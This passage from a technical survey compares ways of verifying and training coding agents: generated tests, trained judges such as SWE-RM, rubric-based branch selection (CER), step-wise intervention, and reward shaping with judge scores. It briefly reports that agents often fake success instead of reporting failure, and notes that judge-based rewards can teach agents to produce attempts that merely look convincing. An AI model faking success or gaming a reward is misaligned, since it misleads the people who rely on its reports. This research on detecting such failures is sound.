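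A judge that receives only the patch has little information about the surrounding project. The best verifier in the study added that context through a task rubric, which Claude wrote after exploring the project and GPT-5 then applied to each patch. It reached 54.2%. The methods ranked in the same order with a weaker agent, Qwen3-32B, where the tests reached 33.6%, the direct judge 37.1% and the rubrics 40.6%. But Raghavendra and colleagues did not give the same judge the full attempts, so their results don't show whether leaving out the commentary helped.

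### SWE-RM, a judge with more training data

Shum and colleagues designed SWE-RM much like the R2E-Gym judge. It reads the whole attempt and the patch, and its score comes from the probabilities it assigns to YES and NO. They built it from a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. They collected more than 400,000 attempts from about 170 projects, compared with 10 projects for the R2E-Gym judge. About 100,000 of the attempts were usable.

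They tested it on 32 attempts per task by each of several agents. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by two of these agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Method of selection | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 51.6 | 67.0 |
| Agentless tests | 52.6 | 65.0 |
| DeepSWE tests | 54.6 | 67.6 |
| SWE-Gym judge | 51.2 | 65.4 |
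| DeepSWE judge | 53.2 | 66.2 |
| SWE-RM | 62.0 | 74.6 |

On Qwen3-Coder-Max, SWE-RM solved 35 more tasks than the best test-based method. It also came first on a third agent, OpenHands-LM-32B, with 48.8% against 44.6% for the next best.

On Qwen3-Coder-Max, three of the other four methods scored below a single attempt, and the best gained only 0.6 points, or three tasks. SWE-RM's advantage in this comparison therefore reflects their weakness as much as its own strength. DeepSWE's tests come from an extended version of the R2E-Gym verifier, and a model much weaker than the agent may struggle to write a test that exposes the agent's mistakes. In Raghavendra and colleagues' study, a stronger model wrote the tests for a weaker agent, and using them to choose among attempts gained 9.4 points over random choice.

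Most importantly, this comparison used only generated tests, so it does not show that a judge can beat good reference tests. No comparison on this benchmark could show that, because the reference tests decide which patches count as correct, and choosing with them would give pass@32 by definition. Shum and colleagues also did not combine SWE-RM with tests. They compared it with each half of DeepSWE's verifier separately, although DeepSWE uses the two together. Given how much the R2E-Gym judge gained from regression tests, an engineer with a good judge should still run the project's existing tests.

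Some of SWE-RM's advantage comes from its larger training set. Above about 25,000 examples, more data did little to improve selection but continued to improve calibration. A judge trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

A judge's context length, the amount of text it can read at once, also made a large difference. If an attempt doesn't fit, the judge can't score it, so a correct patch may not be chosen.

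| Context length (tokens) | Attempts the judge could score (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5 | 66.8 |
| 32,000 | 12.5 | 67.4 |
| 64,000 | 88.3 | 70.6 |
| 128,000 | 99.5 | 73.0 |
| 256,000 | 100 | 74.4 |

With 16,000 tokens, the judge can score almost none of the attempts, and the result is about the same as for a single attempt by Qwen3-Coder-Max. Most of the improvement comes as the judge can read more attempts. Doubling the length from 128,000 tokens made only another 0.5% of the attempts readable, so the last 1.4 points are harder to explain this way and may be partly noise.

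The SWE-Gym judge has a context length of 32,000 tokens and the DeepSWE judge 76,000. These limits probably explain some of their poor results. Before trying a published judge, an engineer can count how many of the agent's attempts would fit in its context.

SWE-RM's training data included attempts by both Qwen3-Coder models, so these tests may overstate its performance. In Yao and colleagues' test on two other agents, the gain was about 3 points, compared with 7.6 for Qwen3-Coder-Max, though SWE-RM also had only eight attempts per task to choose from there.

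### Selection with newer agents

A trajectory judge by itself seems to give a modest gain on agents it was not built for. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) tested four published judges, including R2E-Gym's, on 32 attempts per task by three new agents.

| Agent | Single attempt (%) | R2E-Gym judge (%) | Best of the four judges (%) | Pass@32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Hero-7B | 50.0 | 55.9 | 57.9 | 76.0 |
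| SWE-Hero-14B | 57.4 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 78.4 |
| SWE-Hero-32B | 60.1 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 79.8 |

The R2E-Gym judge closed 19% to 25% of the gap, not far below the 28% in Jain and colleagues' own experiment. No judge was best for all three agents.

General models can also judge attempts without special training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three attempts per task, one each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The attempts it chose solved 78.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, about a quarter of the way from random choice (76.1%) to perfect choice (84.4%). But always using Claude's attempt would have solved 76.8%, so running three agents and a judge solved only seven more tasks than Claude alone.

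Like tests, judges can fail to separate attempts. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applied the same judging method, with a newer model, to 180 attempts at 36 command-line tasks with both successful and failed attempts. Of the 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55. Scores this close together can still be in the right order, but a small error is enough to change which attempt is chosen.

*TestGRAD* (2026) handles ties between patches by revising the tests. It runs the test suite on every candidate patch, and if no test passes on some patches and fails on others, a model revises the suite and the process repeats. A test that does separate the patches shows that they behave differently, but not which one is right, since the test could be toxic. TestGRAD therefore leaves the final decision to a separate checking agent, which uses the test result as evidence.

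Choosing among attempts can take as many tokens as producing them. For DeepSWE-Preview with 16 attempts per task, Han and colleagues counted about 850,000 tokens for producing the attempts and 1,050,000 for choosing among them. The judge used most of the 1,050,000 to read all 16 attempts from start to finish. Tokens that a model reads usually cost less than tokens it writes, so the difference in price is smaller than the counts suggest.

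The paper's own method, LatentSift, filters the attempts before the judge reads any of them. It saves the agent model's internal activations during each attempt and compares them with activations from earlier successes and failures. The filter keeps half of the attempts, and the judge reads only those that also pass the tests. This cut the tokens used for selection by 62%, and the success rate was 60.06%, compared with 59.26% when the judge read everything. LatentSift needs access to the model's activations, so it works with open-weight agents but not with those available only through a company's API.

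## Stopping, steering and branching unfinished attempts

Choosing among finished attempts requires running every one to the end, including those that went wrong in the first few turns. With a judge that scores unfinished attempts, an engineer can end a poor attempt early, advise the agent midway, or continue the best of several branches. At this stage nobody has run the reference tests, and the agent's own tests may be missing or may pass a wrong fix, as the script in the scheduling example does after turn 4.

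The three uses need different things from the judge. Advice, for example, needs a correct diagnosis, which a score can't supply. The table applies each use to the bug fix after turn 4, when the agent has added the special case, and after turn 5, when it has rewritten the helper and two callers crash.

| Use | What the judge must get right | After turn 4 (step value 0.50) | After turn 5 (step value 0.80) |
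|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the attempt | The probability of success | Let it continue | Let it continue |
| Advising the agent | The diagnosis | "Fix the helper for any number of days" | "Update the functions that call the helper" |
| Choosing a branch | The order of the candidates | Drop this branch if another has a rewritten helper | Continue this branch |

The test counts, 9 after turn 4 and 6 after turn 5, would mislead the engineer in every row. A rule that stopped attempts when they broke tests would have stopped this one a turn before it succeeded. Advice to undo the last edit would bring back the special case, and choosing between branches by test count would favour the branch that contains it.

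### When to end an attempt

Ending an attempt is worthwhile if the saved turns would do more good elsewhere. Suppose the engineer would spend them on a fresh attempt, which takes T turns and succeeds with probability p, and the current attempt has R turns left. Comparing the chance of success per turn gives a rough rule:

end the attempt if V(h_t) < p × R / T.

If a fresh attempt takes 40 turns and succeeds 40% of the time, an attempt with 20 turns left should end when its chance of success falls below 0.20. A judge that scores such an attempt at 0.25 when its true chance is 0.10 would wrongly let it continue. In the scheduling example, the threshold is 0.13 after turn 4 and 0.07 after turn 5, and the attempt is far above both.

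Rubric scores suit such a rule poorly because they favour longer attempts. When Yao and colleagues had a judge score the same attempts at every tenth turn, the average score rose from 0.43 at turn 10 to 0.85 at turn 100. Over the same range, the binary cross-entropy, an error measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily, rose from 0.755 to 3.514, whereas a constant score of 0.5 would have given 0.693.

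A judge can also get a high pooled AUC by recognising which tasks are hard. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, trained predictors on prefixes of up to 40 turns, using 3,492 attempts by seven models on SWE-bench Verified. At turn 20, two representative predictors had pooled AUCs of 0.62 and 0.63, while a score based only on how many of 16 other models had failed the task had 0.92. AUC compares pairs of successful and failed attempts, and 99.66% of these pairs came from different tasks. On pairs from the same task, the predictors had AUCs of 0.60 and 0.61, while a score based only on which model made the attempt had 0.72.

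These results show that a pooled AUC is no basis for a stopping rule, but they don't show that prefixes are uninformative. The predictors were simple, mostly based on word frequencies, and each model had attempted each task only once.

What to do next also depends on why the attempt is likely to fail. If the task is beyond the agent, a fresh attempt will probably fail too, and the engineer should turn to a stronger model or a person. Shi and Assunção give a toy example with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, in which the agent succeeds on 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Hard tasks then account for 90% of the failures, and a judge that has learned to recognise them will trigger retries that work only 10% of the time. In the rule above, p should therefore be the chance of success on this task, not the agent's average.

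Retries can still help if the judge picks the right attempts. When two older Llama models attempted 522 tasks at least four times each, differences between repeated runs accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes.

The judge also has to act early. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks. In half of these, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and was beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible failure came at about step 16. Monitoring the partial attempts caught only 3.7% to 8.7% of the failures before recovery became impossible. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that agents typically continue after that point and often fake success instead of reporting failure.

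Counting turns is not a good alternative. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that the relation between length and success reverses depending on whether the comparison controls for the agent or for task difficulty. Reading code before patching it was a more consistent sign of success. This held for all the agents in the study, and an observer can check for it within the first ten steps.

### Advice can do harm

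Acting on accurate predictions of failure can still lower an agent's success rate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that predicted failure with an AUC of 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to the conversation. On a question-answering benchmark, MiniMax M2.1's success rate fell from 64.0% to 38.5% or lower, depending on the version, while GLM-4.7's fell by between 0 and 3.6 percentage points.

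Let q be the share of attempts that fail without intervention, r the share of those that intervention rescues, and d the share of successful attempts that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

qr − (1 − q)d,

which is positive only if q > d/(r + d). In a pilot on 50 games of ALFWorld, q was 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. The threshold was therefore 0.82, and intervention raised the success rate by 4.7 points. The agent won only about a tenth of the games without help, so the estimate of d rests on very few cases.

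A coding agent that solves 60% of its tasks has a q of 0.4, which is much less favourable. If advice rescues 12% of its failing attempts, it can spoil at most 8% of the successful ones before it does more harm than good. An engineer can estimate both rates by running the same few dozen tasks with and without advice.

None of these experiments involved software projects, and the interventions didn't tell the agent what was wrong. *When Agents Go Astray* (Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues, 2025) presents SWE-PRM, which adds a diagnosis by prompting a strong proprietary model to look for problems in the attempt so far. Zhao and colleagues, who used SWE-PRM as a baseline, describe it as giving corrective feedback every five steps, guided by a taxonomy.

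On that schedule, the agent in the scheduling example would get its first feedback after turn 5, too late to prevent the special case. The judge would be evaluating a sound rewrite in a program that crashes. If it diagnosed the crash correctly, its feedback would be to update the callers. If it attributed the crash to the rewrite, its feedback could cause the agent to fail where it would probably have succeeded.

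Zhao and colleagues' system, HiSentinel, checks each action before it runs. A small model allows the action, sends it back with a suggested correction, or pauses the attempt to ask a person for missing information. At turn 4, it could send back the special case before the agent edits any files. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects misbehaviour during an attempt and offers guidance.

Zhao and colleagues trained HiSentinel by giving a larger teacher model a record of what happened after each action. The small model then learned to reproduce the teacher's verdict from only the prefix and the proposed action. The underlying labels came from GPT-5.5, and human reviewers rejected 25.3% of the proposed interventions. A recorded attempt shows only what happened without advice, so a label is an informed guess that advice would have helped.

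The gains reached 14% on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified and 10% on 100 tasks whose descriptions lacked important details. If these are percentage points, the first gain equals seven tasks. On a separate set of failed attempts, HiSentinel located the decisive error exactly in only 9.8% of cases, so its advice may often help without correctly diagnosing that error.

### How CER chooses a branch

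Yao and colleagues' method, CER, avoids the need for accurate probabilities by comparing prefixes of the same task and length. It works in rounds:

1. The agent starts eight attempts and runs each for 20 turns.
2. CER searches its bank of lessons for the six that best fit the task and the current state of the attempts.
3. A model reads the eight prefixes side by side and writes up to six criteria on which they differ, each with a weight and a five-point scale.
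4. A judge scores every prefix on every criterion and has to cite visible evidence for each score. The weighted average is the prefix's total.
5. If some prefixes tie, the model writes extra criteria for those prefixes, and the judge scores them again.
6. CER stops extending any prefix that looks worse than the shorter one it grew from.
7. The agent extends the best remaining prefixes by another 20 turns, with eight new continuations divided among them. When the turn budget runs out, it finishes the selected prefix.

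Because all the prefixes in a group share the same criteria, a judge that is too generous to the whole group can still choose correctly. Suppose each score s_i equals the true step value v_i plus the same error b. The group's average score is then also too high by b, so

s_i − s̄ = (v_i + b) − (v̄ + b) = v_i − v̄.

The error cancels out, so CER still continues the right attempt.

The argument fails if the error varies between prefixes, as it would if one had run for 20 turns and another for 60. This is a problem for step 6, which compares a prefix with a shorter one. There, the judge receives both prefixes and scores the change directly, with 0.5 meaning no progress.

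### What CER gained and what it cost

The table shows what percentage of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks were solved and how many tokens the agent and judge together used per task. The best baseline is a rubric method that Yao and colleagues built themselves. It reads eight finished attempts and has no bank of lessons.

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra (%) | Tokens (millions) | Qwen 3.6 27B (%) | Tokens (millions) |
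|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6 | 3.15 | 64.5 | 0.64 |
| Best baseline | 63.4 | 25.95 | 69.4 | 5.38 |
| CER, 20 turns | 64.8 | 3.96 | 68.6 | 1.89 |
| CER, 40 turns | 65.2 | 6.28 | 70.2 | 3.99 |
| CER, 60 turns | 67.6 | 9.14 | 71.4 | 5.01 |
| CER, 80 turns | 67.6 | 11.22 | 71.0 | 5.34 |
| Perfect choice (oracle) | 76.2 | 25.19 | 78.6 | 5.11 |

At its best, CER closed 51% of the gap between choosing attempts at random and choosing perfectly on Nemotron, and 49% on Qwen, compared with 27% and 35% for the baseline. The comparison isn't quite even, because CER creates new continuations of its best branches while the other methods choose from a fixed set of eight attempts. Its leads of 4.2 and 2.0 points are 21 and 10 tasks, again reported without confidence intervals.

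The savings depend heavily on the agent. On Nemotron, CER beat the baseline with 20 turns, using only 26% more tokens than a single attempt. On Qwen, it needed 40 turns and about six times as many tokens as a single attempt. Qwen finishes sooner, so there is less to save. At turn 40, Nemotron had 313 tasks on which all eight attempts were still unfinished, while Qwen had only 98.

Some of the later results therefore come from choosing among finished attempts. On the tasks where no attempt had finished by turn 20, CER solved 62.9% with Nemotron, against 61.1% for the baseline. With Qwen, it solved 63.7%, against 64.8% for the baseline. The baseline had the advantage of reading whole attempts.

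CER's lessons are also a reason for caution because a strong teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote them after comparing past attempts with known results. CER excluded lessons from the task at hand, but the rest came from other tasks in the same benchmark. A company with a new codebase would have to build its own bank of lessons from attempts with reliable results.

The lessons account for only part of the gain, however. Yao and colleagues removed one component at a time on a sample of 100 tasks and averaged the results over the four turn budgets. Without the lessons, CER lost 1.3 points on Nemotron and 2.3 on Qwen. It lost more, 4.0 and 3.0 points, when it judged each prefix separately instead of side by side. Without tie-breaking, it lost less than a point.

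The rule against extending prefixes that had become worse raised Nemotron's score by 1.5 points but lowered Qwen's by 1.3. An engineer who wants a simpler version could keep only the side-by-side comparison.

### Choosing an action when there is no way back

CER continues the same prefix several times, so it needs several copies of the project as it was at that point. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) studies what to do without such copies. An environment is *non-serializable* if its state can't be reliably saved and restored.

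Their example is a Docker container, the isolated system in which a coding agent often works. Docker's checkpoints may not restore shared memory and background processes correctly. Replaying the agent's commands in a new container is slow, and the result can differ if a command depends on the clock or an outside service.

In this setting, an engineer can't try several actions, test each result and go back to the best. A learned judge can compare the actions before any of them runs, by estimating the *action value*

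Q(h_t, a) = Pr(success | h_t, next action a, policy).

In *one-step lookahead*, the policy proposes several actions, the judge scores each one, and only the highest-scoring action runs. Tests can't score the proposed actions, because they need the code that an action would produce. At turn 4, for example, the candidates might be adding the special case and rewriting the helper, and the judge could score the rewrite higher before either action runs.

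Zainullina and colleagues trained their judge on 80,000 attempts and tested it on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. With four candidates per turn, lookahead raised the success rate of a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 22.8% to 32.4%, averaged over ten runs. GPT-4o improved from 22.0% to 29.2%, although the judge's training data included no GPT-4o attempts. Also using the same judge to choose among ten finished attempts raised the Qwen model's success rate to 44.1%. Both agents are weak by today's standards, and a stronger agent may make fewer mistakes that the judge could help it avoid.

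*SWE-TRACE* applies the idea to a stronger agent, with a judge that learned to rank finished attempts using a rubric written for each task. During a new attempt, the judge scores the prefix with each proposed action added to it, and the system discards the weak candidates before they run. The 30-billion-parameter version gave these results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Method | Tasks solved (%) | Minutes per task | Environment executions |
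|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 63.5 | 22.4 | 70 |
| Several full attempts | 69.9 | 63.8 | 392 |
| Judge-guided actions | 71.2 | 36.5 | 128 |

The lead of 1.3 points over full attempts is only six or seven tasks, but guided search took a little over half the time and a third of the executions. With a 4-billion-parameter agent, guidance added just 1.8 points to a single attempt, compared with 7.7 for the larger model. SWE-TRACE attributes the difference to the larger model having more room to benefit from choosing between actions.

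Searching with a judge also makes its scores less reliable. Zainullina and colleagues found that failed attempts received higher average scores when lookahead had guided them. When the system always takes the highest-scoring of several actions, it tends to pick ones that the judge overrates. An engineer who also uses the judge to end attempts should therefore check its calibration on attempts made with lookahead.

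### Giving the judge the agent's test results

Test results are useful in an unfinished attempt if the judge treats them as evidence rather than as the score. CER's judge reads the tool outputs in the prefix, and 29% of the criteria CER generated concern how the agent checked its work. One criterion, for a Django task, gives credit for a check only if the agent ran it on the edited code, not on a toy example or another installed version.

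For the scheduling library, an invented rubric might have three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Special case (turn 4) | Rewritten helper (turn 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change handles any number of days | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| The agent has tested an input not in the bug report | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The project's existing tests pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The rubric ranks the rewrite first even though its tests fail. If the weights of the first and last criteria were swapped, the special case would win, 0.50 to 0.17. The judge could avoid that mistake by applying a lesson from an earlier task not to give much weight to a pass on the reported example.

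The judge needs the command, the output and the preceding edits for each test run, not just the count. After turn 4, these details show that the agent has tried only the reported example. After turn 5, the error message points to unfinished work in the callers rather than a wrong idea.

If the agent hasn't run any tests, the engineer can run the project's existing tests on a copy of the files and add the output to the prefix before the judge reads it. The copy doesn't need to preserve background processes because the agent will continue in the original environment.

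## Training an agent on tests, judge scores or both

Besides selecting and steering an agent's attempts, an engineer can use tests and judges to train the agent itself, so that its later attempts are better from the start. Errors in the feedback matter more during training, which repeats them over thousands of attempts, and the agent learns to do whatever earns a high score.

### Training on tests alone

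The usual method is reinforcement learning on groups of attempts. The agent makes several attempts at one task, often eight, and attempt i gets a reward R_i. The *advantage* of an attempt is the difference between its reward and the group's average:

A_i = R_i − R̄.

Training makes actions more likely if their attempt has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. If two of eight attempts pass the reference tests and a pass has a reward of 1, those two each have an advantage of 0.75 and the other six each have −0.25. GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

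Tests suit this method well. In a stable environment, they give the same patch the same result every time, and the result doesn't depend on how confidently the agent describes its work. Well-written tests are hard to pass without solving the task. Tests also don't require training a second model, or retraining it as the agent changes.

Their weakness is that a group of attempts that all fail teaches the agent nothing. Every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0, however much computation the attempts took. The same happens when all the attempts pass. If each of K attempts succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that they all get the same result is

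p^K + (1 − p)^K.

The chance that all eight attempts at a task fail is under 1% if the agent solves the task half the time, 43% if its success rate is 10%, and 85% if its success rate is 2%. Tests are therefore least informative on the tasks where the agent most needs to improve.

Partial credit only partly solves the problem. When Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with the share of tests passed as its reward, every attempt in 34.3% of the groups still received the same reward. A judge could score those attempts differently, but the engineer then has to decide how much its scores should count.

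### Adding a judge's score beneath the test result

SWE-RM, the judge that Shum and colleagues also used to select finished attempts, can supply part of the training reward. If s is its score, between 0 and 1, an attempt earns

- 1 + s if its patch resolves the issue,
- s if the agent finishes but the patch fails, and
- s − 0.5 if the agent does not finish.

Suppose four attempts at a task all finish and all fail. Their average judge score is 0.4.

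| Attempt | Judge score | Advantage with tests alone | Advantage with tests and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | +0.2 |
| D | 0.7 | 0 | +0.3 |

With the judge, the agent learns to work more like C and D. This is useful if those attempts came closer to a repair, for example by tracing the fault to the right function. If they only looked more convincing, the agent learns to make attempts that look convincing but still fail.

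A resolved attempt gets a reward of at least 1 and a failed one gets at most 1, so a resolved attempt never ranks below a failed one. But the judge can cause training to reinforce a failure. Suppose one attempt passes with a judge score of 0.3, and the other three fail with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The average reward is 0.55, so the failed attempt that scored 0.6 has an advantage of +0.05. With tests alone, its advantage would have been −0.25. An unfinished attempt with a judge score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.4, so it can outrank a finished failure with a lower reward.

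Dai and colleagues gave their judge less influence. It scores each line of a program between −1 and 1, and the reward is

R = T + λJ,

where T is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if not, and J is the average of the line scores. The weight λ is 0.25 for a failed program and 0.025 for a passing one. A failed program therefore earns at most 0.25 and a passing one at least 0.975. The weight is lower for passing programs because the judge has little to add once the program works, and a larger weight would give the model more reason to pursue judge scores for their own sake.

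The model receives the judge's rewards at the end of each line, so good and bad lines in the same program can get different rewards. SWE-RM instead gives a whole attempt a single score.

Dai and colleagues also used the judge's weights to initialize their training algorithm's *value model*, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished program. The algorithm uses this prediction as a baseline for evaluating what happens next. Starting from the judge's weights can speed up learning without changing the reward.

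### Counting the judge only where it agrees with the tests

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, count the judge's score only if the program passes the tests. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, an attempt earns

R = T + T × J,

where J is between 0 and 1. If the four attempts in the table had all passed, ReCode would give them the same advantages of −0.3, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.3. Since they all failed, it gives them 0. The judge therefore helps with tasks that the model has already mastered and leaves the problem of failed groups as it was.

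A model can still learn from programs that pass their tests. ReCode's judge scores the reasoning that the model writes before its code. In one example, a model trained on tests alone didn't consider negative inputs when it wrote a check for perfect squares. Its program passed the basic tests but failed a stricter set. The model trained with the judge considered negative inputs from the start.

Fan and colleagues had a language model rewrite pieces of reasoning to make them more or less accurate, rigorous and coherent, then trained the judge to prefer the better version of each. But the judge was far from reliable on real reasoning. Given 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning about programming problems, it picked the sound one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

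Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, measure how well the judge agrees with the tests in each group and trust it accordingly. The judge learns alongside the model from the same programs and test results. The advantage is

Ã_i = A_i + αρS_i.

A_i is the test result and S_i is the judge's score, each normalized by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. ρ is the rank correlation between scores and test results within the group, and α is 0.5.

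Suppose two programs pass with judge scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two fail with 0.4 and 0.1. Then ρ is 0.89, and the advantages are 1.61, 1.15, −1.15 and −1.61, compared with 1, 1, −1 and −1 from tests alone. If the scores were unrelated to the test results, ρ would be near 0 and the judge would have almost no effect.

When every program fails, the test results don't vary, so the judge's scores can't correlate with them and have no effect in such groups either. If the judge had ranked both failures above both passes, ρ would be −0.89 and the formula would reverse the scores, giving more credit to the passing program with the lower score. Setting negative values of ρ to 0 would be safer.

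### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to add rewards during an attempt without changing which policy is best. The engineer chooses a function Φ, called a *potential*, that assigns a number to every state. Turn t then earns an extra reward of

F_t = γΦ(h_t) − Φ(h_{t−1}),

where γ is the discount factor used in training. For a coding agent, Φ could be a step judge's score, so that each turn earns the change in the score rather than the score itself.

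The potential of a finished attempt must be 0. If γ is 1 and the attempt ends at turn T, the extra rewards add up to

F_1 + F_2 + … + F_T = Φ(h_T) − Φ(h_0) = −Φ(h_0),

because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The agent can't influence Φ(h_0), the score before its first action. Shaping therefore changes the total reward of every attempt at a task by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best even if the judge's scores are nonsense.

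The table applies this to the scheduling library, with the step values as potentials. It compares the full repair with an attempt that the agent submits as soon as it adds the special case. The last turn of each attempt includes the test result.

| Turn | Full repair | Special case submitted at turn 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the duration code | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| 2. Reproduces the fault | +0.08 | +0.08 |
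| 3. Traces it to the helper | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| 4. Adds the special case | −0.15 | −0.65 |
| 5. Rewrites the helper | +0.30 | |
| 6. Updates the callers | +0.20 | |
| Total | +0.60 | −0.40 |

The totals differ by 1, as they would with tests alone. But the agent now gets credit for tracing the fault, even in the attempt that fails, and is penalized for the special case. It also can't raise its total by repeatedly breaking and repairing the same code, because the gains and losses cancel.

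The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. If four attempts at one task all fail, they have the same total reward, −Φ(h_0), so an algorithm that assigns one advantage to each whole attempt still learns nothing from them. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to each turn separately. Shaping also preserves any faults in the tests, because a shortcut that was the best way to pass them remains the best way.

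Cao and He describe their bonus as a form of reward shaping, but the guarantee doesn't apply to it because it is not a difference between potentials. The guarantee doesn't apply to Dai and colleagues' line scores either.

### Training on unfinished attempts

CER, the rubric method that Yao and colleagues used to choose between unfinished attempts, can replace tests during training. They stopped each training attempt after 40 turns and used the rubric score as the only reward. They discarded the 9.9% of groups in which the judge could not tell the attempts apart or the attempts' scores on the criteria differed too little.

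The method still needs test results beforehand to build its rubrics. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rubric for each task by comparing past attempts whose test results it knew. Yao and colleagues then adjusted the weights of the criteria to fit those results. On 3,410 held-out pairs of attempts, the adjustment raised the rubrics' agreement with the tests from 66.4% to 72.9%. The improvement may be smaller on new attempts, because the attempts in these pairs had already been used to build the rubrics.

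### What the training runs found

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after training with each kind of reward. "Before" refers to the model at the start of reinforcement learning.

| Training experiment | Benchmark | Before | Tests alone | With a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | SWE-bench Verified | | 51.8 | 54.8 |
| Dai and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | LiveCodeBench | 24.9 | 27.5 | 30.1 |
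| Dai and colleagues, Doubao-Lite | LiveCodeBench | 23.5 | 28.2 | 29.8 |
| ReCode | Average of nine scores | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| ExecuCritic, Qwen3-8B | Average of six benchmarks | 40.1 | 44.9 | 48.3 |
| CER (judge instead of tests) | SWE-bench Verified | 44.5 | 49.7 | 51.6 |

Agents trained with a judge scored 1.6 to 3.6 points higher in every row. That consistency is encouraging, but in each comparison the researchers were testing their own method, and most of the differences are small enough for chance to matter.

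Dai and colleagues' figures combine both uses of their judge. With only the extra rewards, the two models scored 28.5% and 28.9%. The judge helped only on answers longer than about 100 tokens, and on shorter ones it made no difference or did slight harm. The judge's training data mattered even more. When the judge learned from all the examples they collected, Doubao-Lite scored 26.9%, worse than with no judge. When the judge learned only from failed programs whose early lines could still lead to a correct solution, Doubao-Lite scored 29.8%.

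ReCode's average includes results from some very small samples. Its scores on the easy and medium LiveCodeBench problems are consistent with sets of 41 and 53 problems. If those are the sizes, seven problems account for nearly half of the average's gain over training on tests alone.

ExecuCritic has better statistical support, since Cao and He trained with three random seeds. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repository tasks, the success rate rose from 14.6% to 18.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9 to 5.5 points for the gain. But the judge also helps after training, by ranking eight candidate programs. The system runs the top three, and if all three fail, the model tries again with the judge's comments. With only one round, the average gain in the table would be 2.0 points (46.9% against 44.9%) instead of 3.4.

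Weighting the judge by its agreement with the tests seems to help. When Cao and He gave the judge the same weight in every group, the average fell from 48.3% to 46.0%. When they left the judge out of the training reward but still used it after training, the average was 45.2%.

To evaluate CER, Yao and colleagues split SWE-bench Verified in three different ways, each with 250 training tasks and 200 test tasks. The confidence intervals, about one point either way, cover only the variation between repeated test attempts. A second training run could give a different result, so the 1.9-point lead is weak evidence that CER is better than tests, though stronger evidence that it is roughly as good. CER also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, not counting the work of building the rubrics.

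Some of that saving comes from stopping attempts early. To test whether the shorter attempts also explain the better result, Yao and colleagues ran attempts to the end, scored them with tests and trained on only the first 40 turns. That version solved 49.8%, almost the same as ordinary training on tests. The small number of training tasks may be a better explanation. TMax, the test-based method in the comparison, originally used 14,600 tasks. With only 250, an agent soon starts repeating tasks, and a judge can distinguish between attempts that tests no longer can.

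CER's scores agreed with the tests on only 60.9% of 21,938 pairs of attempts with different test results, counting ties as disagreements. Such a judge could still train an agent as well as the tests do. Part of the disagreement is not due to errors in judging, because the test result also depends on what the agent did after turn 40. Training also averages over 16 groups of eight attempts in each update, which reduces random error by a factor of four but does not reduce errors that always favour the same kind of attempt.

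### Two judges that selected equally well

The SWE-RM experiments show how much harm such errors can do. Shum and colleagues trained agents with their two early judges, which were almost equally good at selection. The agent improved steadily with one judge, but training with the other became unstable and eventually collapsed.

Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, so a judge can do well at it while scoring the rest badly. Training uses every score, so if the judge ranks a failed attempt above a successful one, the update pushes the agent in the wrong direction, even if a third attempt had the top score. The judge that failed had the lower AUC and the higher calibration error. Both judges were trained on 20,000 examples, but the better judge's examples had two successes for every failure and came from several agents and datasets. The other judge's examples had one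 success for every four failures and all came from one agent and one dataset.

Shum and colleagues also trained agents with a third judge, which was poorly calibrated and had learned from only 5,000 examples. The table compares it with SWE-RM on four other benchmarks.

| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
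| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
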